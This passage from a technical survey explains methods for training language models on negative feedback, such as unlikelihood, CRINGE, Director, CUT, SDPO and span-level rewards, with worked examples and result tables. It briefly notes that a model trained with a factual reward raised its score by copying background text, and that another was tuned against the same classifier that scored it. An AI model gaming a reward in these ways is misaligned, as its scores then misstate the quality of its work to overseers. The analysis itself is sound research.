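Setting $\gamma$ to zero turns the judge off, and the developer can change $\gamma$ without retraining.

A flagged token trains only its own output in the second layer. The researchers therefore tried an extra term that holds all the unlabelled outputs near a neutral 0.5. Suppose the second layer gives Thursday 0.1 and the other days 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the probabilities become 0.23 for Thursday, 0.48 for Friday and 0.29 for Monday. With $\gamma = 5$, the value the researchers used when generating text with their safety model, Thursday drops to 0.0005, and Friday and Monday have 0.62 and 0.37. Here the freed probability does go to the other tokens in exact proportion to their earlier probabilities. Director doesn't learn whether Friday or Monday is better either, unless someone has labelled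 those words too.

In the safety experiment, a 400-million-parameter chat model replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. An independently trained classifier judged 61% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 90% of Director's, or 93% with the extra term. People who compared 150 pairs of replies judged 107 of Director's safe and 54 of the original's. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the original's 17 times, with 66 ties. The safe share was 78% when the shared network was frozen so that only the second layer could learn. Training the network for both jobs slightly worsened its ordinary predictions, and the safe replies were sometimes generic.

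### The three methods side by side

Adolphs and colleagues compared all three approaches on three tasks. The safety task was the same as Arora and colleagues'. In the contradiction task, the model learned from dialogue replies that people had marked as contradicting or consistent. The rated dialogue task used about 22,000 conversations in which people rated each of the model's replies as good or bad, which is close to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This task used a chat model with 2.7 billion parameters, while the other two used the 400-million-parameter model. For safety and contradiction, the table shows the share of replies that a classifier accepted. For rated dialogue, it shows F1, which measures word overlap with human-written replies, on a scale to 100.

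| Method | Safe replies | Consistent replies | Overlap, rated dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

Every method helped a lot, and unlikelihood clearly trailed the others only on safety. Without the extra rounds, CRINGE and Director were about level on the first two tasks. On rated dialogue, the methods differed by at most one point, and a Director variant whose two output layers share parameters matched unlikelihood at 17.5. CRINGE's second round raised overlap on topics seen in training but lowered it from 18.4 to 17.8 on unseen topics, where unlikelihood scored 18.5.

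The 99.9% needs a caveat, because the classifier that scored the safety test had also labelled the model's replies between rounds. The second round therefore trained the model to satisfy the same classifier that later scored it. Adolphs and colleagues also tested with a different toxicity detector, which likewise favoured CRINGE. Neither classifier measures whether a reply is good in other ways. CRINGE answered one obscene insult with "I'm sorry you feel that way" and a question about pets, which is not toxic, but a user might reasonably want a better reply.

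### CRINGE for preference pairs

When someone has written a refinement, CRINGE can use the pair. In Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, the chosen answer gets a likelihood loss and the rejected answer a CRINGE loss, and a gate multiplies both:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad M = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x).$$

$M$ is the chosen answer's lead, $b$ sets how large a lead is enough, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the gate closes. In the clinic pair, the refinement starts at a log-probability of −20 and the original at −12, so $M = -8$. With $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, a setting from the experiments, the gate is 0.45. If training reversed the two figures, the gate would drop to 0.14 and leave more of the model's capacity for pairs it hasn't yet learned. (The published code averages log-probabilities over tokens, where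 the formula adds them up.)

The likelihood term has the same benefit and the same drawback as adding imitation to DPO.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 2023 on 10,000 human preference pairs from AlpacaFarm. A language model then judged the trained model's answers to 805 prompts against those of an older OpenAI model. The win rates below are averages over three runs.

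| Method | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CRINGE on separate good and bad labels | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The paper's headline comparison is between pairwise CRINGE after two rounds and DPO after one, a gap of 4.5 points. With equal rounds, the gap is between one and two points. The first row matters more for thumbs-down data. It uses the same pairs but treats every chosen answer as good and every rejected answer as bad, and it loses six points in the first round. A rejected answer is only worse than its rival and may still be decent, so a binary label can train the model to avoid text that nobody objected to.

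### Innocent words in a flagged answer

A thumbs-down applies to the whole answer. If only "Thursday" is wrong in "The clinic will close at 3 pm on Thursday for repairs", unlikelihood still penalizes all eleven words. Worse, it pushes down each token's logit in proportion to the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives "pm" a probability of 0.95 and "Thursday" 0.6, the push is 0.95 on "pm" and only 0.6 on "Thursday". The correct token adds 3.0 to the loss, and the wrong one adds 0.92.

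Good examples counteract this, up to a point. Suppose "pm" is the right next word in equally many good and bad examples, and the bad ones carry weight $\alpha$. The upward push from likelihood is $1 - p$ and the downward push from unlikelihood is $\alpha p$, so they balance at

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha}.$$

The model would end up writing "pm" only half the time at $\alpha = 1$, but 99% of the time at $\alpha = 0.01$. This may be one reason why the best weights are so small. Xu, Lee and colleagues found that 0.005 to 0.01 worked best for CRINGE, which penalizes confident tokens in much the same way.

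Welleck and colleagues incidentally tested the effect of misplaced penalties by penalizing random tokens in the model's own continuations. Penalizing a random 10% cut repeated phrases by 41% and left perplexity about the same. The model was probably most confident inside its repetitions, so the random penalties were largest there. When they penalized 90%, repetition with the same decoding method returned to its starting level, and the number of distinct words the model used fell by half. A few misplaced penalties are therefore harmless in that setting, but penalizing nearly every token does damage. It is better to find the words the critique is about and penalize only those.

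Too strong a penalty also damages fluency, even though the unlikelihood loss has a floor. Li and colleagues also used this loss to reduce a chat model's overuse of common words. At a weight of 1,000, the model used common words about as often as people do, but its perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4 and its overlap with human replies fell from 0.199 to 0.174. Jiang and colleagues had to train with a tenth of their usual step size, because at the usual size the sequence-level version, which was meant to remove repetition, produced masses of ungrammatical repetition.

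### Learning from a thumbs-down since 2024

Later methods measure how far the whole answer has fallen below its probability under the reference model, and ease off once it has fallen far enough. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a 2024 method for making models forget specific text, amounts to DPO with the chosen answer deleted. What remains, up to a constant factor, is

$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

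Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also from 2024, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which can come from different prompts. Its loss for a thumbs-down answer is $\sigma(\beta(r - z))$ times a weight, where $r$ is the log-ratio in the NPO formula and $z$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' APO-zero treats its rejected answer almost identically. The table shows how strongly each method still pushes an answer down, relative to the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $z = 0$.

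| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Reversed likelihood | NPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These losses also treat correct words differently from unlikelihood. Like reversed likelihood, they push each token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, which at the start is 0.05 for "pm" and 0.4 for "Thursday". That is a sensible default when a critique doesn't locate the error, since tokens the model gave lower probability are more likely to be the wrong ones. It fails when the model gave a wrong token high probability. If "Thursday" had started at 0.99, these losses would hardly push it at all.

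NPO provides no signal about what the model should write instead of the flagged text, and people who use it for forgetting usually add a second loss that preserves the model's behaviour on other text. KTO provides some signal through the thumbs-up answers, but those may be for quite different prompts.

The published comparisons of unlikelihood, CRINGE and Director date from 2019 to 2023 and used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about current systems. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who trained on critiques more often lowered the probability of bad text as part of another method. CH-Wang and colleagues chose APO-down for their edit pairs. Song and colleagues gave below-average refinements negative weights, which is reversed likelihood with a strength set by the reward. Dutulescu and colleagues did the most to address the replacement problem, by weakening the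 penalty on any token whose removal would also make preferred text less likely. Their method needs preferred text, which a lone thumbs-down doesn't provide.

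## How can a critique in prose be traced to the words it is about?

The comment "the day is wrong" is about one word, so penalizing all eleven words of the clinic summary wrongly penalizes the other ten. Xu and colleagues' method, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), locates the word by measuring how a critique changes the model's own probabilities.

### Scoring one answer under two critiques

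CUT needs a prompt, an answer and a negative critique, but no revised answer. The model receives the prompt, the critique and an instruction to write an answer that matches the critique. Instead of letting it generate one, the software feeds it the existing answer and records the probability it gives each token. The software then replaces the critique with fake praise and scores the same answer again.

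If a summary gives the wrong day as "Thursday", that word is more likely when the prompt includes the criticism "the day is wrong" than when it includes praise, because a summary that matches the praise would have the right day. Words the critic didn't object to are about equally likely under both prompts.

With $j^-$ for the real critique and $j^+$ for the fake praise, CUT flags token $y_t$ if

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-) > \lambda\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^+).$$

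Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.1 or 1.2, so a token must be over 10% or 20% more likely under the real critique than under the praise. The table uses invented probabilities to apply the rule to the clinic summary and the critique "The day is wrong, and you left out the nurse."

| Token | Real critique | Fake praise | Ratio | Flagged at λ = 1.1 | Flagged at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
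| "pm" | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.01 | no | no |
| "Thursday" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | yes | yes |
| "for" | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.98 | no | no |
| "repairs" | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.15 | yes | no |
| end of answer | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | yes | yes |

At $\lambda = 1.1$ the rule wrongly flags "repairs". Raising $\lambda$ removes that false alarm but risks missing real faults. The rule also can't flag any token whose probability under praise is above $1/\lambda$, because no probability exceeds 1. At $\lambda = 1.2$ that limit is 0.83, which keeps ordinary words such as "pm" from being flagged. But the rule would also miss the wrong day, "Thursday", if the model gave it a probability of 0.9 even under praise, so it misses the errors the model is most confident about.

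### The loss and the second contrast

CUT applies unlikelihood to the flagged tokens, which form the set $U$, and ordinary likelihood to the rest:

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \notin U} \log p_t + \sum_{t \in U} \alpha\,(p_t^-)^{\gamma} \log(1 - p_t)\right].$$

$N$ is the number of tokens, $p_t$ is the token's probability with no critique in the prompt, and $p_t^-$ is its probability under the real critique. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalty. If "Thursday" has a probability of 0.6 without a critique, plain unlikelihood gives a loss of 0.92. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the weight is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.73. The weight matters more for rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.010 under praise to 0.012 under the critique passes the test at $\lambda = 1.1$, but its weight of 0.012 makes the penalty negligible.

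A second contrast uses the fact that a flawed answer is a good response to a prompt that asks for that flaw. For an answer that drew a negative critique, the second loss, $L_2$, raises the probability of the whole answer when the critique is in the prompt. For an answer that drew praise, it raises the probability of the answer given the plain prompt:

$$L_2 = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) & \text{if the answer is satisfactory} \\ -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

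CUT minimizes $L_1 + L_2$. Training on $L_2$ teaches the model to connect comments with the answers they describe, which probably also helps it detect bad words more accurately.

### What 1,317 critiques achieved

Xu and colleagues tested CUT on the same two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models they used to compare imitation with DPO. They used the same 1,317 critiques for general instructions and 10,827 others for summarization. The instruction columns show the win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, as judged by GPT-4. The summary columns show word overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L, out of 100).

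| Method | Instructions, untuned | Instructions, chat | Summaries, untuned | Summaries, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.87 | 81.09 | 10.87 | 23.44 |
| Imitation of refinements | 4.01 | 79.31 | 25.44 | 34.66 |
| DPO on refinements | 3.11 | 83.22 | 10.77 | 28.18 |
| Write the answer, then its critique | 7.11 | 33.21 | 38.51 | 38.46 |
| Write the answer with the critique in the prompt | 10.22 | 36.67 | 35.29 | 37.46 |
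| CUT | 61.06 | 90.73 | 39.89 | 40.12 |

The rise from 1.87 to 61.06 is very large for so little data. Longer answers may account for part of it, because judge models tend to favour them. Later versions of AlpacaEval correct for this tendency. Xu and colleagues print examples from a separate comparison, in which a CUT model sets out to explain the names of all fifty US states and a DPO model explains two. The CUT model also gives ten handwriting tips where the DPO model asks what the user wants to improve.

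Longer answers can't raise a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model ranks true answers above common misconceptions. CUT raised the untuned model's score from 36.28 to 49.33, and DPO raised it to 41.84. The chat model's score rose from 45.44 to 52.58 with CUT and to 51.51 with DPO. On summaries, CUT beat the best alternative by less than two points.

The gains also shrank as models improved. CUT raised the AlpacaEval score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 71.40 to 86.94, but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score only from 92.70 to 93.04 and Llama 3 8B's from 93.79 to 94.09. Scores that close to the maximum leave little room to measure a gain, so these results provide little evidence about CUT's effect on current models.

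Xu and colleagues then removed parts of CUT from the chat model's training. Without $L_1$, TruthfulQA fell to 39.01 and the summary score to 37.46, the same scores as training with the critique in the prompt. Without the penalty's weight, TruthfulQA fell to 48.84 and the summary score barely changed. When they dropped the detection step and penalized every token in the criticized answers, training failed to converge. This is the study's best evidence that identifying the criticized words matters.

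### Later rounds, and critiques against scores

In another experiment, the chat model answered 1,000 new instructions in each of five rounds, and GPT-4 wrote a critique of every answer. AlpacaEval scores after each round were 89.75, 90.23, 91.04, 91.68 and 90.68. The paper claims that the first round beat training on the 1,317 existing critiques, but its table shows a lower score for the first round, 89.75 against 90.73. The comparison was uneven, because 713 of the first 1,000 answers drew praise and the researchers kept only some of these. The later rounds added about two points at most, and GPT-4 was both the critic and the judge.

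Xu and colleagues compared critiques with scores on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored and commented on each answer. DPO learned from pairs ranked by score, and CUT learned from critiques of the same answers. With 1,000 instructions and four answers to each, CUT led DPO on AlpacaEval by 37.54 points from one starting model and 23.04 from the other. DPO was slightly better on ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is hard. CUT learned from new critiques that GPT-4 wrote for this experiment, while DPO used the original scores.

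The CUT paper asked GPT-4 for new critiques because the comments in UltraFeedback mostly praised the answers. CUT did worse with those comments on all five tests. It scores an answer under the real comment and again under fake praise. Praise doesn't point to a fault, so the two scores differ little when the real comment is also praise. The new prompt told GPT-4 to state the mistakes precisely or reply only "perfect".

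### Bad judges and missing words

CUT depends on accurate critiques, because a wrong one leads it to penalize good words. If a judge wrongly complained about the hour in the clinic summary, CUT's rule would probably flag "3". Xu and colleagues trained their own AI judge on 5,000 of GPT-4's critiques, and its comments raised the chat model's AlpacaEval score by 4.17 points. A judge trained on 3,000 helped little. Adding harder reasoning and mathematics examples to the judge's training made it worse. In one case, it called the answer 100 incorrect and then gave 100 as the correct answer.

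CUT has an advantage with weak models because it doesn't require the model to improve its own answers. Untuned Llama wrote such poor refinements that training on them with DPO did not improve its summary score. Recognizing which words fit a complaint is easier than writing a good answer, although the model still has to understand the complaint.

Omissions remain a problem. The rule flags the end-of-text marker in the clinic summary, but as with plain unlikelihood, penalizing that marker doesn't make the model mention the nurse. If the summary had continued with "Parking is free", the penalty might have fallen on the harmless word "Parking", because the sentence about the nurse should have come first.

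### Aligning the original with its refinement

If someone has written a refinement, a program can find the changed words by aligning the two texts, without using the critique. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, call their version FIGA. They chose 17,333 prompts that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered badly, and had ChatGPT revise each answer with as few changes as possible, using a good reference answer as a guide. An edit-distance algorithm then identified the edited tokens. The loss is

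$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \text{new}} \log \pi(\tilde{y}_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}, x) + 0.5 \sum_{t \in \text{old}} \log \pi(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x),$$

where "new" covers the words that appear only in the revision $\tilde{y}$, and "old" those that appear only in the original $\hat{y}$. In the clinic pair, FIGA raises "Friday" and the whole clause about the nurse, lowers "Thursday", and puts no weight on "The clinic will close at 3 pm on". It therefore handles the omission that CUT can't.

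The second sum is reversed likelihood, which pushes hardest on tokens that already have a low probability. Guo and colleagues limit the harm by penalizing only deleted tokens that had a probability above about 0.55. The table shows how much this choice matters, with each score averaged over seven tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7 |
| Imitation | 31.1 |
| DPO | 32.7 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
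| FIGA without any penalty | 34.2 |
| FIGA with a penalty on every deleted token | 28.1 |

In FIGA's experiments, penalizing every deleted token left the model worse than before training, while removing the penalty lowered the score by only 0.7 points. Most of the gain came from raising the probability of the new words. This is consistent with Yakovleva and colleagues' success in training on corrected tokens alone.

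Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, aligned AI-written medical notes with the versions that doctors and scribes had edited. Their method, SALT, uses unlikelihood for deleted words and likelihood for everything else. One of their examples changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT lowers "takes", "one" and "daily" and raises "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take". It also raises "patient" and "aspirin", which appear in both versions. (The printed formula penalizes the inserted words, which contradicts the description and is probably a misprint.)

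SALT's gains over imitation were small. With a T5 model trained on 1,279 edited snippets, word overlap with the edited notes was 58.4 for SALT and 57.8 for imitation. With GPT-2, which is much smaller than today's models, SALT reached 39.4, imitation 38.1 and DPO 37.9. Yao and colleagues attribute DPO's result to its penalizing the whole original, even though the two versions share most of their words. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), which used SALT on synthetic edits of clinical summaries, makes the same objection.

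Alignment works best when the two texts are close. The clinicians changed about 6% of the tokens, but reference summaries written independently differed from the model's in about 46%, and the researchers had to filter those alignments to keep training stable. Alignment also doesn't distinguish corrections from stray changes. If the refinement ends with an apology, FIGA and SALT both make the apology more likely, whereas CUT would ignore it because the critique never mentioned one. Yao and colleagues add that an edit may reflect one clinician's taste rather than a mistake.

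### Training on the probability shift itself

CUT reduces the effect of a critique to a yes-or-no flag on each token. Several methods from 2026 use the change in probability directly as the training signal. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains one model to match another's probabilities, and in SDPO both are the same model. The "teacher" is a copy that has the feedback in its prompt and an instruction to solve the original problem correctly. It scores the student's existing answer, and the loss is

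$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $f$ is the feedback, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and training doesn't change the teacher directly.

CUT prompts for an answer that fits the complaint, so "Thursday" becomes more likely under the critique, whereas SDPO prompts for a better answer, so "Thursday" becomes less likely. SDPO's teacher can also indicate a replacement, because it gives probabilities for words that the student didn't write. The table compares the first push on each word's score, using the starting probabilities from the unlikelihood example and invented teacher probabilities.

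| Token | Student | Teacher, with the critique | Push from unlikelihood | Push from SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.57 |
| Friday | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Monday | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.23 | +0.07 |

Both losses push "Thursday" down about equally hard, but SDPO gives most of the upward push to "Friday". This works only if the teacher can infer the right day from the notice and the complaint.

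Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on programming problems, using error messages as feedback. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives every token in an answer the same reward. Comparing teacher and student over the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked best, followed by using one token per position, then averaging the signal over the whole answer. The averaged version still beat GRPO, so the feedback text helped even when it wasn't used to locate the error.

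SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, probably because such a small model makes poor use of feedback. When the teacher's prompt also contained the student's full first attempt, the teacher reproduced the same result 30% of the time instead of 10%, and the student's final accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as feedback. When a user asked for an email draft to be more formal, the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" became much less likely. When the next message was an unrelated multiplication problem, the probabilities hardly changed. Training on about 14,000 real conversations with signs of user feedback raised Qwen3-8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 51.9, compared with 50.7 for randomly chosen conversations. The 4-billion-parameter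 version improved more, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't separate helpful feedback from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

The form of the feedback affects which words the signal targets. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher either a step-by-step critique of the student's reasoning or a reference solution. Training with the critique scored 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The critique changed probabilities only where the reasoning failed, while the reference solution pushed the student to change every token, including those in correct steps, because a different derivation uses different words. Aligning an answer with a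 heavily rewritten refinement has the same problem.

Results differ on how precisely the shift in token probabilities locates mistakes. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) found that even a right-or-wrong label changed probabilities mainly on a small subset of tokens. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives an example where the shift was nearly uniform and rewarded stock phrases as much as words specific to the problem. The papers used different teachers, which may explain the difference.

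The usual measure of the shift, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, can also mislead. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a case where feedback raises the correct token from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The log-ratio is 0.03 for the correct token and 0.18 for the wrong one, so training on it would favour the wrong token. The paper instead divides each change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction, which gives 0.60 for the correct token and 0.002 for the wrong one. CUT's rule also compares ratios, and the weight on its penalty guards against the same problem.

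Other methods train on only some positions. *Learning What to Distill* (2026) learns which tokens to use. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) found that, in models that judge answers, language feedback disproportionately affects the tokens that name the judging criteria.

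## How do marked spans become rewards for parts of an answer?

Methods such as CUT penalize words in answers that someone has already criticized, while a reward model can also score answers that nobody has read. But the usual reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. If a ten-sentence answer scores badly because of one false claim, training lowers the probability of the nine good sentences too. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

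A dense reward reduces this problem by scoring parts of the answer separately. Annotators mark the spans they object to, and developers train reward models to find similar faults in new answers.

### Adding up the rewards

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, each type of error has its own reward model, and the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

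Here $k$ runs over the types of error and $j$ over the segments that reward model $R_k$ scores. $T_j^k$ is the position of a segment's last token, so each reward comes at the end of its segment. The weight $w_k$ sets how much an error type counts, and the last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Suppose the clinic's notice also says that the clinic reopens at 8 am on Monday, and the model summarizes the notice in four sentences. The first sentence gives the wrong day and the last is redundant. The table uses the study's weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. Before weighting, a segment gets +1 if it has no errors and −1 if it has any. The completeness score of 0.5 for the whole answer is invented for this example.

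| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic will close at 3 pm on Thursday for repairs. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.20 |
| Patients with urgent needs can call the on-call nurse. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
| The clinic reopens at 8 am on Monday. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
| The reason for the closure is repairs. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

The total is 1.75. The redundant sentence is true, so it adds 0.2 even without the completeness score, and the model gets a higher reward for writing it than for stopping. The sentence would lower the total only if the relevance weight were above 0.5.

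Most of these studies train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change the model. A second model, the value model, predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a token more likely if the rewards after it exceed that prediction, and less likely if they fall short. Prediction errors further ahead count for less, with a common setting discounting them by 5% per token.

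Suppose the value model predicts 0.8 for every sentence. If we ignore completeness and the drift penalty, the first sentence falls short of that by 1.0 and the last by 0.6. A single score at the end would place the whole 1.6 shortfall at the final token. The table shows how much blame three words would receive if every word were one token.

| Word | One score at the end | A reward after each sentence |
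|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" | −0.42 | −1.06 |
| "nurse" | −0.74 | −0.28 |
| "repairs" (last word) | −1.60 | −0.60 |

With a single score, the wrong day receives the least blame of the three because it is furthest from the end. A very good value model could correct this by lowering its prediction as soon as "Thursday" appears, but it would have to learn to recognize wrong days using only scores for whole answers.

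### Three kinds of error, three reward models

The cleanest test of reward timing in the 2023 study concerned toxic text. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic language, and an existing classifier supplied the reward. One version of training used the classifier's score for the whole text, while the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward plus a constant, so both versions measured the same thing but gave the reward at different times. The highest toxicity score among four continuations averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. Each version used its own tuned settings, so timing may not explain the entire gap.

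The larger experiment used questions that need a paragraph-length answer drawn from Wikipedia passages. Workers marked faults in answers from T5-large, a small model that predates ChatGPT. They agreed little on the exact boundaries of a span, so the researchers chose larger units of text to judge, on which agreement was reasonably high. The table shows the resulting design.

| Type of error | Segment judged | Agreement between two workers | Reward model's accuracy |
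|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% (choosing between two answers) |

The factual model takes the passages as input along with the answer, while the relevance model takes only the question and the answer. The completeness model gives a score instead of a verdict. The researchers trained it on pairs of sampled answers, ranked by how well they covered the same passage sentences as the workers' corrected answers. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model on the same workers' overall preferences. It picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, which is consistent with the workers' lower agreement on pairwise choices.

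The researchers then trained one T5 model with the three rewards together and another with the overall preference reward. Human judges compared the two models' answers to 200 test questions. They found the three-reward model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. That model also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. On overall quality, the judges preferred its answers in 61 comparisons and the other model's in 49, with 90 ties, and chance could easily produce that lead. The evidence is therefore stronger for gains on particular faults than for a gain in overall quality.

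Developers can use the weights to control the model, with some side effects. The researchers changed only the relevance weight and measured the results with the reward models themselves.

| Relevance weight | Clean on relevance | Clean on facts | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

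Raising the relevance weight made answers shorter, less complete and, surprisingly, less factual. More than 80% of the factual errors were in the sentences that answered the question directly, so a model can raise its share of true sentences by copying background from the passages without fixing its answer. Removing the relevance reward raised the average length to 179, and the model copied long stretches of the passages. When the factual reward was removed instead, the length fell to 78, and the model answered directly but made up more.

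### Marking errors instead of correcting them

Translation researchers had tried training on marked errors earlier. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, mostly translation students, to check German translations of TED talks. The annotators marked the wrong words in some sentences and corrected the translation in others. Correcting took about five times as long as marking.

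Participants also made more corrections than the errors required. They left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking errors, but only 0.3% unchanged when correcting them. The researchers list over-editing, or changing translations that were already adequate and fluent, as one of three major problems with the corrections.

To train on the markings, the researchers multiplied the log-probability of each token by −0.5 if the annotator had marked the token and by +0.5 otherwise. The table shows BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, on other parts of the same talks.

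| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| All corrections | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrections (about the same effort as all the markings) | 24.1 |
| Markings | 24.6 |
| Randomly placed markings | 24.1 |
| Markings reduced to one number per sentence | 24.5 |

For the same effort, markings improved the model more than corrections did. But reducing the markings to one number per sentence worked almost as well, so their exact location mattered little here. Credit assignment is a smaller problem in a text as short as a single sentence. Three raters found the model trained on markings better than the original on 43% of the translations they compared and worse on 36%, a modest improvement.

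The annotators also disagreed about how much of a sentence to mark. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.20 for markings and 0.54 for corrections. Annotators could not mark missing words or wrong word order, and asked for a way to do so.

### Weighting errors by severity

Professional translators who evaluate translation systems often label each error as minor or major as well as marking it. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained directly on about 59,000 translations annotated in this way, without a reward model. For a marked span, the loss is

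$$-|w| \log(1 - p_{\text{span}}),$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens. The weight $w$ is 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. This keeps the severity ranking that a preference pair loses.

Treating the span as a unit also affects how much training pushes down each token. In one of their examples, the model translates "adversity" as "disguise", which it writes as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake lies in "dis", since "guise" is the natural token to follow it. If "dis" has a probability of 0.5 and "guise" 0.98, ordinary unlikelihood on each token pushes "dis" down by 0.5 and "guise" by 0.98, while the span loss pushes "dis" down by 0.48 and "guise" by 0.02.

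Zhang and colleagues apply likelihood training to the text before the first error and ignore the correct text after it. In the clinic summary, their method would ignore "for repairs" because it follows the error "Thursday". The method significantly outperformed imitation and DPO on the same English-to-German data, and was always among the best methods for Chinese-to-English translation.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Human annotators mark good and bad spans in the agent's work. One training method weights each token in the likelihood loss according to its mark. Reweighting can't explicitly push the model away from bad behaviour, so the paper also adapts KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, to spans. This version adds up the log-ratios of the tokens in each span, compares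 the sum with a running average over all spans, and then treats good and bad spans differently in training.

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024), Ramos, Almeida and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. An automatic evaluator, xCOMET, marks errors in each new translation and labels their severity, and every word in a marked span receives the reward for that span's severity. The researchers tried five ways of turning severity into numbers. The table shows the results for English to French on COMET22, an automatic quality score. Training only to imitate reference translations had reached 86.01.

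| Rewards | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
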